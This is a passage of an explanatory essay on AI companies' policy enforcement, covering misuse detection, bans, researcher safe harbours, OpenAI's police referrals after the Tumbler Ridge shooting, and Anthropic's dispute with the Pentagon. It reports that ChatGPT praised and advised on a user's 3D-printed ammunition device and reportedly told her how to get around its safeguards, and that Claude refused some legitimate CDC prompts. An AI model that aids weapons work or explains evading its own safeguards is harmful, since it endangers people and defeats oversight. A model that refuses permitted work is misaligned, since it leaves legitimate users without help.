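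Three weeks is a long time for these attackers. In another break-in, the criminals went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An investigation that takes days can't prevent such an attack, so the victims depend on real-time safeguards. Punishing the account is also awkward in this case, because the customer whose key the criminals stole had probably done nothing wrong.

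Investigations can improve later detection. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards and investigators had found these accounts. It concluded that the most dangerous attackers stood out for how well they coordinated AI tools, and no longer for their technical skill. The company updated its classifiers to detect signs of such coordination.

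Anthropic's threat reports are useful evidence of what attackers do with AI, but not of how well the company detects them. Anthropic chose the cases and describes them as its most notable and novel, not as typical. In these cases, it found no malicious use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, except for one attempt to copy a model's abilities. The stronger safeguards on those models may have worked, but the reports would also omit any attacker who escaped detection.

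### Wrongful bans and privacy

A wrongful ban is a more serious problem for someone who uses Claude at work, such as a programmer who has connected it to her tools and her clients' projects, than for someone who uses it to plan holidays. Anthropic lets people with banned consumer accounts log in to export or delete their data, so they can keep their old conversations.

One user's suspicious activity can have consequences for everyone else at a business. *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately*, a post on the programmers' site dev.to, cites reports of companies that lost access for the whole organisation. It also suggests that administration, appeals and billing may not stay coordinated when this happens. These reports describe particular incidents, so they don't show how common the problem is, but a small firm could reasonably keep a second supplier in case it happens.

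The campaign site No AI Lockout argues that a public complaint sometimes gets a company's attention when an ordinary appeal does not. It wants companies to genuinely review every appeal and give the user the actual reason for the decision. Reasons would help honest users show what the company had misunderstood, but they would also help criminals learn how they were caught. A company might therefore name the rule it thinks the user broke without describing how it detected the violation.

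Detection also reduces users' privacy. In the invented example, reviewers would have to read roughly 10,000 harmless conversations to find 86 violations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their worst moments, and a classifier for self-harm is likely to flag these conversations. Players of AI Dungeon objected when Latitude's staff began reading their private stories.

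EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reports that Anthropic may use consumer conversations to improve future models if the user has given permission or the conversation has gone through a safety review. A classifier's false flag could therefore affect both who reads a conversation and whether it is used for training, even if the user refused permission.

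Anthropic's investigators can also learn a great deal about an account. In the Russian case, they described the group's targets, its tools and the online nickname of one of its members. They will also examine some journalists, security professionals and novelists, because they cannot know in advance which accounts belong to spies.

### The proposal for a safe harbour

Independent safety researchers are especially likely to look like violators. For example, to test whether a model will help with a cyberattack, they have to ask it to. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid such tests without permission, so some researchers will presumably avoid them for fear of losing their accounts.

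Longpre and other researchers have proposed a safe harbour for people who test AI models in good faith, for instance by reporting a flaw privately before publishing it. A company would promise in advance not to take legal action against them. A broader version would also protect their accounts. Testers would still have to behave responsibly, but they would not need the company's permission to start.

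Henderson and Lemley found account suspensions but no lawsuits, so a promise not to sue would, alone, remove a threat that companies have rarely, if ever, carried out and leave the more likely penalty in place. It would still have some value, because a university's lawyers may worry about a lawsuit even if nobody has brought one before.

Companies have mostly responded with permission schemes, such as Anthropic's verification programmes. By 2025, OpenAI also had a public bug bounty, which paid outsiders who reported certain flaws. These schemes are more useful to researchers whose plans suit the company than to critics who want to test something it would prefer to leave alone. A company that approves researchers in advance can turn those critics down.

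Companies have reason to be cautious about offering safety researchers a safe harbour. One criminal in Anthropic's 2026 report claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the firms he had broken into and extorted. Others would surely claim to be safety researchers if that protected their accounts. A good safe harbour would therefore have to depend on what people did, such as whether they kept stolen data or harmed anyone, rather than how they described themselves. An outside body could judge disputed cases, since the company has an interest in the result.

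### The rule against cruelty to Claude

Since November 2026, Anthropic has prohibited users from engaging in "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* quotes the company as saying that the ban applies to extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel with "no discernible purpose". The rule does not cover ordinary frustration, disagreement, dark fiction or research on the model.

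Anthropic considers the moral status of language models uncertain and began to study their possible welfare in 2025. It does not claim to know that Claude can suffer, but if cruelty might harm the model, a rule against pointless cruelty is worth having as a precaution, because users lose almost nothing by following it. People who are confident that models have no experiences might still accept the rule as a way to discourage cruel habits that could carry over to how users treat people, though Anthropic does not rely on that argument.

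Claude itself can enforce the policy by ending a conversation on Claude.ai or in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic introduced this ability in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in August 2025, for rare cases in which the model had tried to redirect the user and failed. The user can start a new chat immediately, so the penalty is very mild compared with losing an account, and a mistake by the model does little harm to an innocent user.

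Sood (2026) notes in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the rule against cruelty does not mention bans. But Anthropic can suspend or close accounts for breaking any rule in the policy, so it could still ban someone for cruelty. A novelist or researcher whose work looked cruel out of context would then depend on a reviewer to recognise its purpose.

### What companies disclose about enforcement

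*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared how much 13 developers disclosed about their models and business practices. It scored each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using reports from seven companies and public information about the other six. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

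Under two of the indicators, a company earns one point for disclosing how it enforces its acceptable-use policy and another for publishing enforcement statistics. A related indicator, on the safe harbour, gives a point for disclosing the company's policy on legal action against outsiders who test its models in good faith. A company can presumably earn this point without promising much protection, because the index measures only disclosure.

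The previous edition also asked whether companies gave users reasons for a penalty and let them appeal. Klyman found in 2024 that companies disclosed little about either. Wan and colleagues replaced these questions with ones on enforcement statistics and regional differences in policy. The statistics are a useful addition, but a company could now earn full marks on enforcement even if it banned people without explaining why or letting them appeal.

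The companies did best in the part of the index that covers use of the models after release, which includes these indicators. They averaged 17.8 out of 36 there, compared with 9.2 out of 34 on the data, computing power and other resources behind the models. Anthropic met every indicator that OpenAI met except two, on bug bounties and how long the company keeps data, so Anthropic disclosed at least as much as OpenAI about enforcement.

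The fall in the average score exaggerates how much companies have changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the two editions, and Wan and colleagues made several of the others stricter. They also added low-scoring companies such as xAI. But some of the decline seems real. Fourteen companies prepared their own reports for the 2024 edition, twice as many as in 2025, and some stopped disclosing information they had published before.

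Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little incentive to aim for a high one. The three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Corporate customers have leverage that users of free accounts lack, because they can ask detailed questions before signing a contract.

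## When companies report users to the police

Banning a user protects a company's service, but a banned user who plans to shoot a colleague can still do it. To protect the colleague, the company can make a referral, which is a report to the police or another authority about a user it thinks is dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), most enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only the company and the user.

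Mistakes are also more serious when a company reports a user to the police. A wrongly banned user can appeal to the company, but once the police have a user's conversations, the company cannot take them back or control what happens next.

US law requires companies to report the child sexual abuse material they find. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Governments also ask OpenAI for users' data, and made 28 emergency requests in the same period. OpenAI decides for itself when to contact the police about threats of violence, and people who suffered from one of its decisions are suing it.

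### The Tumbler Ridge case

Tumbler Ridge is a small town in northern British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account. Human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken the usage policies and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her to the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

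The Next Web (2026), drawing on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes a disagreement inside OpenAI that O'Leary does not mention. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence. Some saw "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and recommended contacting the Canadian police. OpenAI's leaders applied what a spokesperson later called a "higher threshold" and decided not to contact them.

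If this is right, the detection process worked until the last step. Software found the account, and several of the people who read it thought it was dangerous. Both the staff and their leaders asked whether the risk was imminent, so their disagreement seems to have been about how much evidence was enough.

Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered her second account only after her name became public, and then passed it to the police.

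The ban therefore failed even to keep her off ChatGPT. If OpenAI had referred her to the police, officers would have had eight months to talk to her and her family and to find out whether she could get a gun. They might also have found no grounds to act. By not calling them, OpenAI took away a chance of preventing the attack, though nobody can know how good a chance it was.

### What OpenAI changed

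Canadian ministers questioned OpenAI at a meeting on 24 February, and O'Leary sent her letter two days later. She wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a dangerous user may not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police if it discovered the account today. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

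O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", so at least some of this work came before the shooting. OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned for violence, which might have brought Van Rootselaar's first account back to somebody's attention. O'Leary did not mention any such review in the letter.

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). A few days later, OpenAI published its policy on violence, under which it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Futurism's *Too Little,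 Too Late* criticised the company for not mentioning Tumbler Ridge in the policy.

Gizmodo reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reviewers could tell the police about a user who posed an imminent threat to others. That basic test has hardly changed, but OpenAI now accepts less explicit evidence that a threat is imminent.

The Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after OpenAI banned the account, which is not "imminent" in any ordinary sense, so OpenAI's leaders may have applied their test correctly and still made a terrible decision. If OpenAI would refer the same account to the police today, it must be reading "imminent" loosely. A test based on how credible the threat is and how many people could die would match its stated practice better.

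OpenAI has also added steps short of calling the police. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that these include letting ChatGPT end a chat and letting the company pause an account.

| Step | When OpenAI may take it | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a chat | The user appears to be fixating on violence | The user |
| Pausing an account | The user has had several such chats | The user |
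| Banning an account | The user has committed an offence that OpenAI punishes with a ban | The user |
| Notifying a parent | A teenager with a linked account shows possible signs of acute distress | The parent |
| Referral | Conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others | The police |

These steps give reviewers more choices when a user worries them but does not meet the threshold for a referral. A pause might calm the user down, but it might also lead them to switch to another company's chatbot.

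Anthropic says it shares information about misuse with the authorities where appropriate. It is harder for outsiders to hold Anthropic to this statement than to hold OpenAI to its test, although OpenAI's test also depends on the company's own judgement.

### What the referral figure leaves out

OpenAI published its first quarterly figure for referrals to law enforcement on 30 October 2026, in a post that its *Safety* page lists as *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. It made more than 200 referrals between July and September, and wrote that they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots".

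That is a little over two referrals a day. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so it referred at most about one in a million of them. OpenAI may be reporting only the most serious cases, or it may be missing many.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not disclose which countries or agencies received the referrals, what share involved threats to specific people, or how many arrests or charges followed. OpenAI also gave no figure for an earlier quarter, so readers cannot tell whether the new criteria have led to more referrals.

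OpenAI also did not say how many cases its reviewers considered but decided not to refer, as happened with Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. The published figure therefore would not reveal whether OpenAI had made the same mistake again.

A breakdown by type of danger would also help. The Decoder, also citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI suspended their accounts but reported none of them to the authorities, and the law did not require it to. Many of these users were probably curious or testing the model, but someone who seriously wants to make a poison may be as dangerous as someone who writes about guns.

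OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first should appear in early 2027 and cover the second half of 2026. It will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to any particular statistics. The most useful would be the number of cases that reached the final stage of review, the share that OpenAI referred, and the share in which the police found a real danger. OpenAI might struggle to provide the last, because the police do not have to tell it what they found.

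### The lawsuits

By April, the family of a girl seriously injured in the shooting had sued OpenAI for negligence. Thirty more plaintiffs joined the litigation in September, bringing the total to 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported that Eby blamed the company for the new lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation.

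British Columbia filed its own suit later that month in a federal court in San Francisco. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province alleges the review team recommended a referral and OpenAI's leaders refused. The province also alleges that OpenAI "proudly represented that ChatGPT was safe" while leaving its protections "inadequate and unenforced". This second claim could matter for other promises, because it treats OpenAI's public assurances as something the company can be held to. The province sued in California because OpenAI made its decision in the United States.

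OpenAI had already asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, as Weichel reported on 18 September. It argues that a court in British Columbia should hear them, because many witnesses and records are there and the case raises questions about Canadian policing, mental health care and gun regulation.

OpenAI also denies that it had any duty to call the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) quotes the company's argument that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI has made a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

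The comparison with a therapist helps OpenAI in some ways. A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge how dangerous people are, while OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of strangers. Scenarios about gun violence may not identify a particular victim, either. But OpenAI's staff had read these conversations, and the company had a procedure for deciding whether to call the police. The plaintiffs can reasonably reply that a company that takes on that decision should make it carefully.

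A ruling against OpenAI could lead some companies to review fewer conversations if only companies that review them can be liable for failing to report them. A court or legislature could avoid this by also expecting companies to do a reasonable amount of monitoring.

OpenAI also defends ChatGPT's conduct. It told the court that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and it accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. The magazine Mother Jones, however, reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer and later advised her on improving it, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). ChatGPT also reportedly told her how to get around its safeguards.

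The 1,800 refusals are evidence that the safeguards often worked, but they also make it harder to argue that there were few warning signs. If many of the refusals came from the second account, OpenAI's models were repeatedly refusing requests from a user the company had already banned for violence, and the company still did not recognize her.

According to the Chinese news site ifeng, OpenAI said in its motion that after ChatGPT gave a series of cautious answers, Van Rootselaar wrote that she disliked the new version and would use other AI tools, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. OpenAI offers this as evidence against the claim that its autumn 2025 updates made violent content easier to get. But it also shows why refusing requests cannot replace referring users to the police. A user who finds one chatbot too strict can take her plans to another, where the first company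 can't see them.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the conversations secret. She ordered their release on 8 December, except for parts such as advice on making weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited privacy law and the continuing police investigation, but neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. The court has not yet decided whether to dismiss the families' claims, and the province's suit is proceeding at the same time. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone.

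### How much evidence should a referral need?

One argument for a lower threshold is that the police can find out more than the company can. OpenAI sees only what a user types. The police can check whether the user owns a gun, has threatened a neighbour or has frightened a teacher, and those facts may change how an ambiguous conversation looks. A company that waits until the conversation alone is convincing may wait too long. Missing an attack is also a worse mistake than prompting an unnecessary police visit, because an apology can't undo an attack.

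The first argument against it is that most referrals, like most automated flags, would concern harmless people, because real attackers are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 users a year write about violence in an alarming way and five of them will attack somebody. If the company reports the 500 most alarming users, it might include three of the attackers and 497 harmless people. If it reports all 10,000, it adds the other two attackers and another 9,498 harmless people, or 4,749 for each extra attacker.

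Whether that is worth it depends heavily on what the police do. A short conversation at the door is a minor intrusion, justified by a chance to save several lives. But armed officers who burst into a house at night can kill someone, and a company that sends referrals to many countries cannot control how the police respond. The police would also have less time for each case, so the two extra attackers might not get much attention.

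Referrals also expose users' private thoughts to the state. It is uncertain whether the law protects chatbot conversations as it protects email, though users may assume it does. Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT.

Some people would probably stop asking for help. A new mother may be terrified by unwanted thoughts of harming her baby and have no intention of acting on them. If she expects a visit from the police, she may not tell a chatbot about the thoughts, and it won't suggest that she see a doctor. We don't know how many people would react this way, but the risk is greater when the threshold for reporting is vague, because people like her can't tell whether it covers them.

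OpenAI was right to lower its threshold for reporting users after Tumbler Ridge, but it should not report everyone who writes about violence. It could give less weight to how soon an attack might happen and more to whether the user wants to carry it out and has taken a practical step, such as getting a weapon. That would distinguish the frightened mother from someone preparing to attack a school. If executives want to overrule trained reviewers who recommend a referral, OpenAI could also require a written reason and a second opinion from an outside expert.

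### The arrest in Brazil

OpenAI supported its claim about disrupting violent plots with links to two news reports. One covered a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other, from the Kyrgyz site open.kg, cited the BBC and described how police in Espírito Santo, a state in Brazil, had arrested a farmer aged 36.

According to Rijo's summary, the authorities accused the man of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son, so he was arrested around 20 June. OpenAI must have referred him before the third quarter began, so this case is not one of the 200 it was meant to illustrate.

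If the accusation describes the conversations fairly, OpenAI was right to report him. The victim was identifiable, a child who could not protect himself, and the discussion went on for two months, which should meet even a strict threshold for reporting. Because the case was clearer than Van Rootselaar's appears to have been, it is weak evidence about whether a lower threshold would work.

The man denies guilt. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal, because a sentence about killing a child might be a plan, a line in a story ChatGPT was helping to write, or an answer to a question it had asked. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, OpenAI complains that the plaintiffs quote conversations selectively, but if the lawyer is right, OpenAI gave the Brazilian authorities a selective record too.

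The public evidence does not show whether the arrest saved a boy's life or put an innocent man in jail for nearly two months. OpenAI could reduce the risk of a mistake by sending investigators both sides of the relevant conversations, though they would then see more of the user's private life.

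## Government and military customers

Governments are much harder for an AI developer to police than a fraudster with one small account. A government can offer contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and it can regulate, sue or blacklist a company that displeases it. Its armed forces and intelligence agencies often run models on classified systems that the developer cannot monitor. It can also object to the rules themselves, arguing that elected officials, not a company's policy staff, should decide whether to do something the law allows.

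AI companies have written looser rules for governments than for everyone else. In 2026 Anthropic refused to give up its last two limits on what the US military could do with Claude, and the government tried to bar the company from federal work. The lawsuits that followed made emails, contract terms and technical arrangements public, so outsiders know far more about these two limits than about most others.

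### Separate rules for governments

OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. When the news site The Intercept reported that OpenAI had removed the phrase, the company said it still prohibited using its tools to harm people or develop weapons, but that some national security work fitted its mission. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on cybersecurity tools.

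The old ban was too broad, since it treated software that schedules army doctors' shifts like software that selects targets. But it was easy to apply, because OpenAI only had to know who the customer was. Enforcing a ban on weapons requires knowing what the customer does with the model, which OpenAI may not be able to see.

OpenAI now requires its own review and approval for national security and intelligence work, as it does for police work. In October 2024 it published principles for such work, which commit it to democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability. They are too general to show which uses it would approve. For example, an agency that wants to translate intercepted phone calls might be tracking a terrorist or a journalist, and the principles do not specify what evidence OpenAI would need to tell the difference.

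Anthropic's usage policy allows the company to tailor restrictions in contracts with some government customers to the customer's "public mission and legal authorities". Anthropic must judge that the contract and its safeguards limit the harm adequately, and nobody outside the company reviews that judgement.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, whereas an ordinary customer could lose their account for using Claude to break into a foreign network.

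The terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision. Anthropic had almost no means of enforcing either ban. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitoring cannot block an answer. Anthropic also cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model already running on Pentagon systems. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". If an officer had used Claude to monitor Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a leak, if at all.

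The Pentagon did not treat these terms as a danger at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans.

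The demand soon applied to the whole industry. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, head of the Defense Department (now called the Department of War), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's contracts for AI services. They had 180 days, according to AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*.

An "any lawful use" clause lets a government customer use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's own policy forbids it. Although the military has to obey the law anyway, this is a bigger concession than it may sound, because the customer's own lawyers interpret the law, often in secret, and the permitted uses expand whenever Congress or the department relaxes a rule.

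Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained his objections in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency can legally buy location records from data brokers. Analysts could use these records to study only a few people, but a model could profile millions. He also argued that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons decisions in which a mistake could kill the wrong people.

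Only the argument about weapons depends on Claude's weaknesses. If models become more reliable than soldiers at identifying targets, Anthropic will need a different reason to keep the weapons ban. But better models would make the surveillance problem worse.

Amodei wrote that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models, not from "second-guessing" how the Pentagon ran its operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the terms unacceptable.

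Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let the department exclude it from sensitive systems, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

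These two threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the other that it is too important to do without. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

### The blacklist

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Agencies such as the Pentagon had up to six months to phase the technology out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer that supplies the military from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this ban.

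The formal letter arrived on 4 March and was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei told customers that the letter applied only to their use of Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. But by then agencies with no role in warfare, including the Treasury and the federal housing regulator, had announced they were dropping Anthropic. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company, worried about what the designation meant for them. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

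Two days before the letter arrived, Michael signed the memorandum that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Negotiations were still under way when the letter came, and that same day he emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

### The government's case

The government's central argument is that Amodei, whom nobody elected, should not set limits on surveillance and the use of force. Congress and the courts set those limits, and voters can remove the officials who act within them. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the company's limits. A commander facing an incoming attack would hardly have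 time for such a call.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier reserving control over lawful uses when the military depends on it, because officers then cannot plan with confidence.

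The Pentagon also worried, according to Michael's memorandum, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that the company might alter a future version before delivering it. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal* that government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not inspect them as it would hardware.

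To show that the danger was real, Michael cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. He wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects the incident to press reports that Anthropic had asked Palantir, a defence software company, about the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that he had no objection to that use of Claude.

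Finally, the government argued that cancelling Anthropic's own contracts would not be enough. Other contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the Pentagon, and the department wanted it removed from those too.

The argument about who decides is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose a supplier that accepts its terms, but a much weaker reason to punish one that states its own terms openly and lets the customer leave. Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help. The proposed phone call also looks less sinister in context, because Anthropic was offering a way around its bans, though a clumsy one.

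The technical argument is stronger than the sabotage story suggests, because a model's trained refusals can obstruct a government without anyone intending harm. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. A developer that considers some lawful military acts wrong might also train a model that hesitates over them. But the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque model, so its only remaining objection was that it distrusted Anthropic.

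### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had based the designation on two statutes, and the second can be challenged only in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore filed two lawsuits on 9 March, and they have so far produced opposite results.

| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
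| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: the judge blocked the measures temporarily | 8 April: the court refused to suspend the exclusion |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the designation was unlawful | 25 September: the exclusion was lawful, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

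In California, Judge Rita Lin's injunction of 26 March also stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's order, but it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. After the D.C. Circuit refused similar relief in April, Anthropic could work with other federal agencies but not on Pentagon contracts, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

Lin decided most of the California case in Anthropic's favour on 27 August. She held that officials had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising the government. She relied heavily on the government's statements. Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance".

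Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before blacklisting it. Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and she read it as aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. The law requires the Pentagon to consider less drastic measures first, and she found no sign that it had. The only real analysis behind the designation was Michael's four-page memorandum, dated three days after Hegseth announced the result.

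She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also stressed that the Pentagon could pick any AI supplier it liked.

The D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) a month later. Judge Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Rao joined, and Judge Henderson dissented. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its operation. The majority decided that a person can manipulate something without bad intentions. It had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were "noble", but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

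Anthropic argued that it had no hidden way to switch Claude off. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. The majority accepted that Hegseth could break completely with Anthropic instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. It also thought urgency justified acting first and hearing Anthropic afterwards.

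Henderson replied that "manipulate" appears in a list with sabotage and malicious functions, so it should mean something similarly deceptive. She did not think Congress meant the law to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other threats.

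Henderson's reading is more convincing. If "manipulate" covers any control over how a product works, then almost every software supplier that enforces a licence poses a supply chain risk. The industry association CCIA, which backed Anthropic in court, makes this point in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). But the majority applied a broader statute than Lin did, and it had "no quarrel" with her reading of section 3252.

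The courts' findings about free speech are harder to reconcile. The refusal was certainly one cause of the punishment, because Hegseth tied his ultimatum to a contract term. But a contract dispute does not explain why the housing regulator had to stop using Claude, or why contractors had to end unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin reviewed those measures, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. The public criticism best explains why the punishment went so far beyond the Pentagon's needs.

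The government's later conduct also casts doubt on its fears. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and according to press reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, was starting to use it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse predicted that day that it would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain stands until the court agrees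 to rehear the case.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. It published extracts and named three limits: no domestic mass surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two look almost identical to the limits Anthropic had just lost its contract for defending.

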